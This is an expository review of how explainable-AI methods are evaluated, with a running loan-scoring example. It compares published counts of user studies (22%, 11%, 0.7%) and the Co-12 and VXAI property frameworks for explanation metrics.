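# Systematic reviews of how AI explanations are evaluated, and what they show about practical usefulness

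## What it means to evaluate an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for presenting aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. Much of the demand for these methods comes from deep neural networks, whose millions of learned parameters nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have published hundreds of explanation methods and evaluated them by showing a few examples, computing a score or running experiments with people. Systematic reviews, which gather published studies by rules fixed in advance, record these practices. They are also relevant to whether explanations that score well are useful to anyone.

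In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a model needs explaining when people cannot completely write down what they want from it. For example, a bank may want its loan model to be fair but be unable to define fairness well enough to test for it. Someone then has to examine the reasons for the model's decisions and judge whether they are fair. A model that sorts post by postcode doesn't need this because its goal is easy to define and test.

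Lending is a good running example because much of the literature uses it. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant earns £30,000 a year, uses most of the credit on her cards and missed a payment last spring. The model gives her 560 points, the average approved applicant has 600, and the bank turns her down.

### Five kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. Here it might break the 40 missing points into 25 for card use plus 20 for the missed payment, minus 5 for her long time in the same job. For images, where the inputs are pixels, researchers draw the numbers as a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

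A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which also gives the general form: the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all others constant. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would alter the result. The statement concerns only inputs and outputs, so the bank can give it without disclosing the model's internal workings.

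An example-based explanation compares the applicant with similar people in the bank's files and shows what happened to them. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper on an IBM software toolkit, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recommend this kind for a loan officer who wants to check the model's decision about one person. They would rather tell a refused applicant the few factors she could change.

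A bank executive cares less about single cases than about whether the model behaves reasonably overall. The suggested explanation for this reader is a surrogate, which is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. An analyst runs many applications through the bank's model, records its decisions and fits a short list of rules to them, such as "refuse if card use is above 70% and there is a missed payment within the year". These rules are a global explanation because they cover the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas a local explanation covers a single decision.

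A text explanation gives reasons in sentences. In one version that Arya and colleagues describe, the model learns from past loan officers' decisions and the reasons they wrote down. It then returns a decision and a reason in the officers' own language.

These kinds overlap. Some methods fit a small surrogate model around one decision and read attributions from it, and some reviewers classify counterfactuals as examples. The distinction between an explanation and the method that produces it matters more for evaluation, because a generally reliable method can still produce a bad explanation for a particular applicant.

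### Why inspection is not enough

To find out whether the loan model predicts well, the bank can wait and see who repays. It has no such record for the explanations. Suppose that the attribution for our applicant puts most of the weight on the day of the week on which she applied. Perhaps the method is broken. Or perhaps the method works, and the model really has picked up an accident in the training data. There are four combinations:

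| What the model relies on | Explanation method | What the loan officer sees | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debts | Sound | Income and debts | Nowhere |
| Income and debts | Faulty | Day of the week | In the method |
| Day of the week | Sound | Day of the week | In the model |
| Day of the week | Faulty | Income and debts | In both |

The officer sees only the third column. An odd explanation can come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method alone, and an officer who guesses wrongly will scrap a working model or keep a bad one. A sensible explanation is no safer, because when both are faulty, the faults can hide each other and nobody has a reason to check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four cases for image classifiers and marks only one, a sound model with a sound method, as a case where judging an explanation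 by how it looks leads to the right conclusion.

A faulty explanation method might return "income and debts" for every model. Its output would look right whether or not the model was sound, but would carry no information about the model.

Researchers generally can't check an explanation against the true one, because no true explanation is available. If one were, it would itself be a good explanation and nobody would need the method, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Researchers can instead create data for which they know the correct answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modified datasets so that it was known what a correct attribution had to contain, and found several deficiencies in three common methods. In the loan example, this would mean rewriting the old files so that one field decides every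 outcome, training a model on them and checking whether the attribution finds that field. A failure would be informative, but a pass would be weaker evidence because the bank's own model, trained on its real files, would still be opaque.

Researchers show very little about an explanation method when they present a few reasonable-looking explanations without measuring anything. Reviewers call this practice anecdotal evidence.

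### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in at least three ways. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how well it fits what people expect, and so how readily it convinces them. Usefulness is whether it helps someone do something better.

Suppose the model refused our applicant mainly because of her postcode. An explanation that names the postcode is faithful. The loan officer may find it implausible, since a postcode is no obvious sign of whether someone repays, and the applicant can do little about it unless she moves house. A regulator who suspects discrimination would find it very useful. Now suppose the explanation names her card balances and the missed payment instead. Everyone finds this convincing, but it is not faithful. She pays off the cards and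 applies again, and the bank refuses her again because her postcode hasn't changed.

An explanation can be true and plausible but still useless. The model might well have approved the applicant at £45,000, but few people can raise their income by half. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes this objection to counterfactuals. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. One might require less debt and more savings, and another a better-paid job, and the applicant needs the one she would find easiest to act on. The advice can also become outdated. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a counterfactual guarantees the outcome only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies.

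An explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is artificial, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit, but users will do better with any explanations that look even slightly better when the model is right, whether or not they are faithful. An experiment in which loan officers make better decisions is therefore evidence only that the explanations are useful.

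Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Text explanations run this risk when a separate component learns to write them from human examples, because that training rewards sounding human whether or not the explanation reflects how the model works. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations lose information by simplifying. They want researchers to report how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

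An attribution divides up the difference between an applicant and a comparison group, which the analyst must choose because the model does not determine it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines one declined applicant while keeping the model the same. When the comparison narrows to successful applicants with more similar histories of late payment, use of revolving credit becomes the leading reason for the decline. US credit rules describe more than one such comparison, including one with applicants at or just above the passing score and one with all applicants. Two attributions can therefore disagree even when both are accurate about the model.

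*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the notices in which US lenders explain refusals to argue that anyone who measures faithfulness has to justify the comparison, the test and the way of combining results. The justification can come from the form of the explanation, the disclosure rules or the purpose of the disclosure.

The usefulness of an explanation depends on who is using it and why. Wachter and colleagues list three things that a person affected by a decision may want: to understand it, to contest it, or to learn what to change. A loan officer wants to know when to overrule the model. An officer who does this well shows what researchers call "appropriate reliance", accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The short paper *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* describes how the research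 organisation FinRegLab tested explanation tools for consumer lending from seven technology companies and from open-source projects. FinRegLab judged fidelity, consistency and usability separately, and usability included whether a tool could help a lender find a less discriminatory model.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and on what task. Their scheme has become the standard vocabulary.

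Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing their real task. For example, loan officers would decide applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would measure whether the explanations helped them catch the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with a demanding baseline, which is how much the officers gain from explanations written by other people. Success in such a study is strong evidence because the study directly tests what the bank wants. This is also the most expensive kind of evaluation, since experts are scarce, their time costs a lot, and the experiment needs careful design.

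Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, usually lay participants, on a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might read an applicant's details with an explanation and predict the model's verdict, which is called forward simulation, or work out what would have to change for the model to approve the application. Researchers avoid paying experts and can recruit far more people, but they still need time, money and usually ethics approval. However, participants don't do the real job, and someone who can predict the model's verdict will not necessarily make better lending decisions.

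Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality and computes it, such as the number of rules in a surrogate model, or how much the score changes after deleting the inputs that an attribution ranks highest. This takes few resources and can cover thousands of explanations, but choosing a suitable proxy is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automated proxies most appropriate for a class of explanation that studies with people have already supported. For example, a researcher who presents a shorter rule list as an improvement is relying on others having shown that people cope better with shorter lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept proxies for methods still in early development and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

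This condition is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human judgement should be kept out of any test of faithfulness, because the two concern different proxies. Users can confirm or refute that the length of a rule list reflects its ease of use, but they cannot see faithfulness, for which the deletion test is a proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, report a related complaint, that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expect. User studies can still establish whether explanations that do well on the deletion test also help people, which a good score alone does not show.

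Doshi-Velez and Kim left the link between the levels as an open problem. They imagined a large grid with real tasks down the side, explanation methods across the top and measured performance in every cell. Researchers could use it to learn which properties matter for which tasks, but each cell would need its own study in a real application. In the meantime, they proposed that the claim should match the evaluation. Someone who says that a method helps loan officers should test it with loan officers, or with people doing a closely related task.

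### How a systematic review works

Reviewers who study how explanations are evaluated fix a procedure before they start. They choose databases or conferences and search terms, discard results that are plainly off topic, read the rest against written inclusion rules, and record the same facts about every paper they keep. Many follow PRISMA, a reporting guideline under which they state how many papers remained at each stage, so that others can check the selection. Some also snowball, or follow reference lists to papers that the search missed; Dembinsky and colleagues traced evaluation metrics back to their original proposals this way. These steps make a review repeatable, but the result still depends on the search terms and on the denominator, the total number of papers used to calculate a percentage. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability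 with Humans*, found 128 papers that tested explanations with people. That is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers that matched their XAI keywords, and 54% of the 237 on-topic papers that also matched their terms for human testing. They read only papers that matched both sets of terms, so the 0.7% figure is based on the assumption that no other paper included a human test. Their terms for human testing required a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback" in the title or abstract. "Study" was not on the list, so they would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study".

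## Reviews that count how explanation methods are evaluated

Published figures for how often XAI researchers test explanations with people range from under 1% to more than half. Most of that spread comes from differences in which papers reviewers include in the total and whether they read whole papers or rely on abstracts.

### Early counts

One of the oldest figures, 5%, comes from a survey by Adadi and Berrada (2018), and later papers describe it in two ways. According to Nauta and colleagues, it is the share of papers that evaluated their own method and quantified its relevance. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) appears to report the same count, but describes it as the share of 381 papers that focused explicitly on evaluating XAI methods in more depth. That description would leave out a paper that introduces a method and tests it briefly,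 so if it is right, researchers could have tested far more than 5% of their methods.

Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool. Only 21% contained "any form of evaluation, except from toy examples", as Nauta and colleagues quote them. The 21% figure covers both older advice-giving systems and modern machine learning, because the period starts long before deep neural networks became the usual thing to explain.

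Anjomshoae and colleagues found that 32% of papers on explainable robots and software agents had no evaluation, 59% had an informal user study, and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. The share of papers with an evaluation is therefore either 68% or 9%, depending on whether informal studies count, which every later reviewer also had to decide.

Suh and colleagues cite two smaller counts. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) looked at 23 papers from a workshop on XAI and found no empirical testing in any of them. Only four cited relevant work from the social sciences, and one built a model on it. Miller and colleagues called their review a "light scan of the literature". Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, and 17 had no user testing. The other eight (32%) had some, but the sample is so small that one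 paper changes the figure by four percentage points.

These figures can't be read as a trend over time, because the field and the definition of evaluation differ from one to the next.

### Twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues produced a much more detailed count. In May 2021 they searched a computer-science bibliography for papers from twelve leading conferences on AI, computer vision, language, data mining and the web. They found 606 papers from 2014 to 2020 with a word beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" in the title. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces, which left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model, including 312 that introduced a new one.

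They calculated their percentages from the 312 papers because they wanted to know how researchers evaluate a method when first presenting it. The other 49 papers only contributed metrics to their catalogue.

Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. These shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the papers must have included both a quantitative evaluation and a user study.

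Nauta and colleagues also report that 23% of the papers with a user study recruited domain experts, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312. At least one later review lists the 23% beside the other figures as though it were also a share of all the papers, which makes tests with experts look more than four times as common as they were. That reading can't be right, because it would mean that more papers recruited experts than ran a user study at all.

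Some of their rules lower the counts. They read only the main text of each paper, so a paper whose metrics were in an appendix would count as anecdotal. They also left out measurements of the model's accuracy and of computing time, reasoning that neither concerns the quality of the explanation. And they counted checking a model for bias with explanations as using the method rather than evaluating it. This last rule is debatable when the question is usefulness, because one purpose of explanations is to find real biases.

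Much of the measurement behind the 58% was of qualities other than faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues recorded which of twelve qualities each paper measured. Seventy-three papers, or about 40% of those with a quantitative evaluation, measured only one, and it was often plausibility. Across all the papers, the two qualities measured most often were plausibility and how well the explanation accounts for the model's output, with faithfulness third.

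A quantitative evaluation can still test only whether an explanation looks right to a person, as an anecdotal one does. For example, a researcher might draw a saliency map for a photograph of a bird, compare it with a box that somebody drew around the bird, and report an overlap of 80%. The score measures how well the map matches a person's idea of which part of the image the model should use, but the model may have identified the bird from the branch.

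Some authors who reported no metrics argued that their model was interpretable by design and needed no test. In response, Nauta and colleagues cite Lipton's point that even a simple kind of model becomes unreadable once it is large enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg's view that models described as interpretable should meet the same standards as any other explanation. A few authors offered mathematical proofs instead of measurements.

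Over time, the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%, excluding 2014 and 2015, which had five and three papers. Papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one became considerably more common in 2019 and again in 2020. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation in the field is maturing.

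They also compare their figures with the earlier 5% and 21%, but concede that their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference. The trend within their own sample is better evidence because the same team applied the same rules to every year. It shows that researchers were computing more scores in 2020 than in 2016 but were no more likely to test their methods on people, which is a narrower conclusion than "maturing" suggests.

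The title search would have missed papers with "saliency", "attribution" or "counterfactual" in the title but no word for explaining. One example is *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced one of the best-known attribution methods at one of the twelve conferences. It is unknown whether the methods in such papers were evaluated better or worse than the rest. The choice of conferences probably has a larger effect on the 22% figure. None of the twelve specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and journals were not included. The figure therefore describes the leading AI conferences, and it could be higher or lower in the rest of the literature.

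### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues tried to cover the whole literature. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a large database of abstracts. They included preprints, which made up about a quarter of the results. The search returned 18,254 papers with XAI keywords in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user interview" or "human feedback".

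Three people with XAI backgrounds then scored each of the 253 papers and settled disagreements together. They discarded 16 papers as off topic, mostly reviews and philosophical arguments. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested the explanations on people in some way and 109 had not. Some of the 109 had compared the method's output with labels people had written earlier, or used data from people to train the method. Others claimed the method was explainable by design. Suh and colleagues did not count any of these as tests on people.

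The 0.7% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that none of the other 18,001 papers, which nobody on the team read, included a human test. If 5% of them did, the overall figure would be 5.6%, and if 20% did, it would be 20.4%.

The share was probably well above zero. The search misses abstracts that mention only a "user study". It also misses those reporting that "twenty radiologists" or "twelve loan officers" tried the method, because it looks for words like "user" and "human". And many papers that include a small user study don't mention it in the abstract, where space is short and the new method takes up most of it.

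Other reviews have found more user studies by searching elsewhere. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Seidel and colleagues, 2022) found 97 papers with user studies over five years in just nine AI and human-computer interaction venues. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, they would make up 3.3% of the total. This is only a rough indication because the overlap between the two collections is unknown, but 128 is clearly a minimum.

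Suh and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. That is true, and 7% would still be low. About one in sixteen of the unread papers would have to contain a human test for the error to be that large. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and nothing in the study's design shows that the error is smaller than that.

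Reading a modest random sample of the unread papers would settle most of this. If 15 out of 300 had human tests, the share among all the unread papers would probably be between 3% and 8%. Another team could draw this sample because Suh and colleagues published their exact search terms. They present their study as late-breaking work and plan to refine the search themselves.

The denominator also has problems, though they matter less. It includes papers whose title or abstract contains "XAI", or has a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Some of these papers apply a standard explanation method to a scientific dataset and never claim to have improved explanations. Suh and colleagues accept that a scientist who uses explanations to discover something may need no user test, since other scientists can check the discovery directly, but they assume that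 such papers are a small minority.

They also reduced the total by about 6%, the share of off-topic papers they had found among the 253, and the result was still about 0.7%. The off-topic share may be higher in the full set, because papers that mention human testing are more likely than most to be about an explanation method. But even if half of the 18,254 papers were off-topic, the figure would only double to 1.4%, and the user studies they did not read could change it far more.

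In the same data, 46% of the 237 on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts mention human testing or feedback contained no human test. This result is more reliable than the other one because people read all 237 papers. Suh and colleagues call these papers with "claims about humans", which is a little unfair to some of them, because an abstract that describes training a model on human feedback matches the search without claiming that anything was tested on people. So 46% overestimates how often authors promise a human test and don't deliver it. The result does show that a keyword search of abstracts is a poor way to identify user studies, which is also a reason not to use one to rule them out.

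### Conference papers from 2023 to 2025

The review by Nauta and colleagues stops at 2020. The best count of more recent work is in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). They took papers from six meetings of three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. They searched the abstracts for keywords, then used a large language model to select the papers that were primarily about explainability. This left 617 papers, and they used the model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each one.

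The review classified 77% of the papers as mainly contributing a new method. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. Another 4% claimed to have simulated a user study without participants. About 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, so papers at these conferences were more likely to propose a way of scoring explanations than to claim to have tested explanations on people.

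Moshkovitz and colleagues say that they counted claims. The model recorded whether a paper claimed to test faithfulness, but they didn't ask it to judge the quality of the test. A paper that deletes the top-ranked inputs once and reports a single number counts the same as one that runs many controls.

They checked the model's answers against their own reading for 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% is a serious problem when the share being measured is 11%. A model that wrongly answered yes for 12% of papers would report user studies in 12% of them even if there were none. The model probably makes fewer errors on whether a paper claims a user study, since that is one of the easier of the twenty questions, but 25 checks spread across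 all twenty are too few to confirm this.

The difference between this 11% and the 22% from 2014 to 2020 doesn't show that user studies have halved, because Nauta and colleagues covered twelve conferences, including ones on vision and language. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from the 2025 meetings of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), they found user studies in 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers. Those two figures rest on very little data, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues report 79 related papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but their percentages for most questions, including this one, fit totals of 26 and 56. If those were the real totals, only five CVPR papers and eleven ACL papers had a user study.

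Differences in which papers were counted explain only a little of the gap. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while the 617 papers include some that did not. Even if every user study among the 617 came from a paper that introduced a method, the share of such papers with a user study would rise only to about 14%.

The topics of the papers have also changed. Of the 617 papers, 31% were about explanations in terms of higher-level concepts, including those that researchers extract from inside a network, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs internally. (A paper could count in both groups.) Much of this work is for other researchers, so the people doing it may see less reason to recruit participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism at methods that claim to be useful to someone,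 and exempt research whose main purpose is to understand how networks work. It would have been more informative if they had calculated the share of user studies separately for these two kinds of research.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) compares eleven surveys of evaluation metrics from 2021 to 2025 and likewise finds that practice is heavily skewed towards functionally-grounded evaluation, with tests on people underrepresented. Surveys of one field draw on many of the same papers, so the eleven shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations.

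### Comparing the denominators

22% and 0.7% can both be correct calculations because the two reviews identify user studies differently. Suppose a paper at a leading AI conference introduces a new attribution method. The abstract describes the method as explainable AI and emphasizes its speed, and the sixth section reports a user study with 30 participants. Nauta and colleagues would count this as a paper with a user study, while Suh and colleagues would count it as a paper without one because the abstract doesn't mention it.

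The second paper, from an engineering journal, predicts the strength of concrete and uses a standard attribution method to show which ingredients matter. It has no participants and introduces no new explanation method. Nauta and colleagues would not find this paper, but Suh and colleagues would add it to their total. Both kinds of paper make the 0.7% smaller, the first by lowering its numerator and the second by raising its denominator.

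| Reviewers | Papers in the denominator | How they looked for a test with people | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers about explainability at three conferences, 2023–2025 | Had a language model answer a question about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI keywords | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the 253 that matched | 0.7% |
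| Suh and colleagues | 237 on-topic papers that matched the search for human testing | Read the papers | 54% |

The 22% figure is the best one to use for how often researchers at the leading AI conferences tested new methods on people in the years up to 2020. The 11% figure is more recent but less certain, and covers three of those conferences. The 0.7% figure shows only that at least 0.7% of papers with XAI keywords report a human test. The title of Suh and colleagues' paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, presents this minimum as a maximum.

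Still, the share across the whole literature could well be lower than 22%. If a third of the 18,254 papers introduced a method, 22% of those tested it on people, and none of the other papers did, the overall share would be about 7%. Nobody has measured either of the first two shares for the whole literature, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the overall share could be lower without anyone having miscounted.

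In all the large counts, most researchers who present an explanation method do not test it on people. The share who do is 7%, 11% or 22%, depending on the count, and even fewer test it with the intended users.

### How good the user studies are

A paper counts as having a user study regardless of the study's quality. Suh and colleagues had concerns about many of the 128 papers they accepted. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many didn't disclose the participants' expertise or whether they had any connection with the authors. Students often stood in for the professionals the method was meant for, and some studies that did recruit experts had only two or three.

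The questions were also often weak. In many papers, researchers asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws. A yes to the first question is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

Pičulin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their 607 papers. They report that most of the user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline comparison, or placebo explanations, and that they poorly reflect real users and applications. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly reports that researchers describe their tasks poorly, run studies without a realistic context, and test too little with the explanations' intended users.

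A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content. The term comes from medicine, where researchers compare a new drug with a dummy pill because patients often feel better after taking a pill with nothing in it. A bank might tell our applicant, "We refused your application because your score was below the level required for approval." She already knew she had been refused, and she doesn't learn why her score was low.

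Suppose a researcher shows one group of applicants an attribution and another group nothing, and the first group reports greater satisfaction. The attribution may have helped them, or they may simply have liked being given a reason. A third group, given the placebo, would distinguish between these possibilities. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that this is a serious problem for evaluations based on satisfaction, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will please people more than no explanation.

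Reviewers disagree about how evaluation should change. Nauta and colleagues want more automated measurement. They cite critics who say user studies are rarely replicable or comparable, and that studies on online platforms often depend on badly paid workers. A researcher can also generate thousands of explanations by changing a few settings, far more than participants could assess. Pičulin and colleagues think the field already relies too heavily on functionally-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations without human participants. They want better user studies and more recognition for the people who run them.

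Suh and colleagues agree with Pičulin and colleagues, and compare explanation methods with medicines. Drug companies don't sell a new drug based only on biological theory and experiments on mice, and Suh and colleagues see no reason to release an explanation method for high-risk decisions on comparable evidence. They respond to the objection that participants are biased and hard to recruit by arguing that researchers already use standard datasets for testing AI models that are also biased and also took a long time to collect.

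The counts can't settle this disagreement. Suh and colleagues compare using automated metrics to testing drugs on mice, which companies do because the results are some guide, though an imperfect one, to what will happen in people. If a good score on an automated metric is a similar guide to whether an explanation will help its users, the shortage of user studies is tolerable. Otherwise, most of the methods in these reviews have no evidence of usefulness.

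## Reviews that catalogue metrics and propose frameworks

Researchers need to know which metrics exist and what each one measures before they can test whether a good score predicts usefulness. Many reviewers have tried to list them. Dembinsky and colleagues compared thirty reviews, which list between 6 and more than 80 metrics each. Some lists are short because they cover only one kind of explanation. Reviewers also differ in whether they count variants of a calculation as separate metrics or as one.

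Most reviewers sort metrics by property. A property is a quality that an explanation should have, such as brevity, and a metric is a calculation that measures that quality as a number. A bank that wants brief refusal letters could count either the reasons or the words in each letter. The two counts can rank letters differently, because one long reason may use more words than three short ones. Metrics for faithfulness can also rank explanations differently, and it is then much harder to tell which metric is right.

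### Co-12

Nauta and colleagues collected properties of good explanations from theoretical papers. They merged those with different names but similar meanings, which left twelve, and gave each a name beginning with "Co".

| Group | Property | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Tells the truth about the model |
| Content | Completeness | Covers as much as possible of what the model does |
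| Content | Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs |
| Content | Continuity | Stays similar for similar inputs |
| Content | Contrastivity | Distinguishes this outcome from others that could have happened |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Uses features that people understand, related in simple ways |
| Presentation | Compactness | Keeps things short |
| Presentation | Composition | Has a clear format and structure |
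| Presentation | Confidence | Gives accurate information about certainty |
| User | Context | Suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | Agrees with what people already know and believe |
| User | Controllability | Lets the user interact with it or correct it |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Completeness has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes, and output-completeness is how well it accounts for the model's output. For example, our loan applicant scored 40 points lower than the average approved applicant, and 20 of those points were due to her missed payment. An explanation that names only the missed payment is correct, but it accounts for only half of the difference.

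Nauta and colleagues found 29 ways of scoring explanations without participants and listed each under its main property. Correctness has six and completeness has four, while consistency, composition, confidence and controllability have one each. Researchers used them even more unevenly. About 60 papers tested coherence by comparing explanations with an answer that people expected, but only two scored confidence information and two scored controllability. Papers that introduced a method most often measured coherence, output-completeness and correctness, followed by compactness and covariate complexity.

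Context is the property closest to usefulness. Nauta and colleagues consider user studies the natural way to evaluate it, but they found two methods that need no participants, each used in two papers. One scores how hard it would be to make each change that a counterfactual recommends. Earning £5,000 more would be rated easier than earning £50,000 more, and becoming younger would be rated impossible. The other method simulates users. A researcher might decide in advance that users would not trust certain inputs, then test whether the explanations could alert them to predictions that depend on those inputs. Both methods rely on the researcher's assumptions about what users need or find difficult. If those assumptions are wrong, a good score is weak evidence of usefulness.

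They separately list methods that need participants. In one, participants learn from explained examples and then have to give the right answer for new cases without being shown any explanations.

Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many of the twelve properties as possible and reporting a profile, instead of declaring a model interpretable or not. They accept that no method is likely to do well on all of them, since a complete explanation tends to be long and a correct explanation of a strange model will look strange.

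### VXAI

Dembinsky and colleagues built the VXAI framework (short for "evaluation of XAI") to cover automated metrics for every kind of explanation. They couldn't find those metrics with a simple keyword search, because researchers usually introduce a metric inside a paper about a new explanation method and have no shared vocabulary for it. The team instead searched three databases for existing surveys and followed the references back to the papers that first proposed each metric.

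They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and included 362. Of these, 317 came from reference lists, 39 from a manual search and colleagues' recommendations, and only 6 directly from the database search. This approach should work well for metrics old enough to be covered in surveys. It is weaker for new ones, because the database search ended in January 2025 and the team did not look for later papers that cited the ones they had found.

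The 362 papers contained more than 400 metrics, many differing only in settings or dataset details. Dembinsky and colleagues merged them into 41 groups and excluded four other metrics that they considered conceptually flawed or unrelated to any of their properties.

Dembinsky and colleagues label each group with the kinds of explanation it suits. Their five types are feature attributions, examples (including counterfactuals), surrogates, text and concepts. Concept explanations describe a model's behaviour through higher-level ideas instead of individual inputs. For the loan model, a concept might be "financial stability", which no single field on the application form records. They don't count a sentence produced by inserting an attribution into a template as a text explanation, and would evaluate the attribution itself.

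They also label each group with one or more of seven properties, several of which combine or narrow those in Co-12:

| VXAI property | What a good explanation method does | Closest in Co-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reflects the model's true reasoning | Correctness and completeness |
| Plausibility | Fits human expectations | Coherence and contrastivity |
| Parsimony | Keeps explanations concise | Compactness and covariate complexity |
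| Continuity | Explains similar cases similarly and resists manipulation | Continuity |
| Consistency | Gives the same explanation when run again | Part of consistency |
| Coverage | Provides an explanation for every case | None |
| Efficiency | Runs quickly and works with many models | None |

The two reviews use "fidelity" differently. Nauta and colleagues use it for a metric that compares the answers of an explanation, such as a surrogate, with the model's own answers. They stress that it measures output-completeness, not correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for the whole property of faithfulness, and include agreement between a surrogate and the model among its metrics.

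Suppose the bank's short list of rules gives the same decision as its model for 95% of applications. This counts as evidence of fidelity in VXAI, but in Co-12 it counts only as evidence that the rules account for the model's output. The rules might refer to card use while the model relies on postcodes where many heavy card users live. Nauta and colleagues are right to separate correctness from completeness, since a regulator looking for discrimination would need to know about the postcodes. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that the two are hard to test separately, and that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or includes an irrelevant one.

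The reviews also disagree about what consistency means. Nauta and colleagues define it partly as giving the same explanations for two models that produce the same output for every input, at least when the explanation method sees only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this requirement out because two models can reach the same decisions by different reasoning. If one bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode and another's refuses her because of her card use, two different explanations may both be right.

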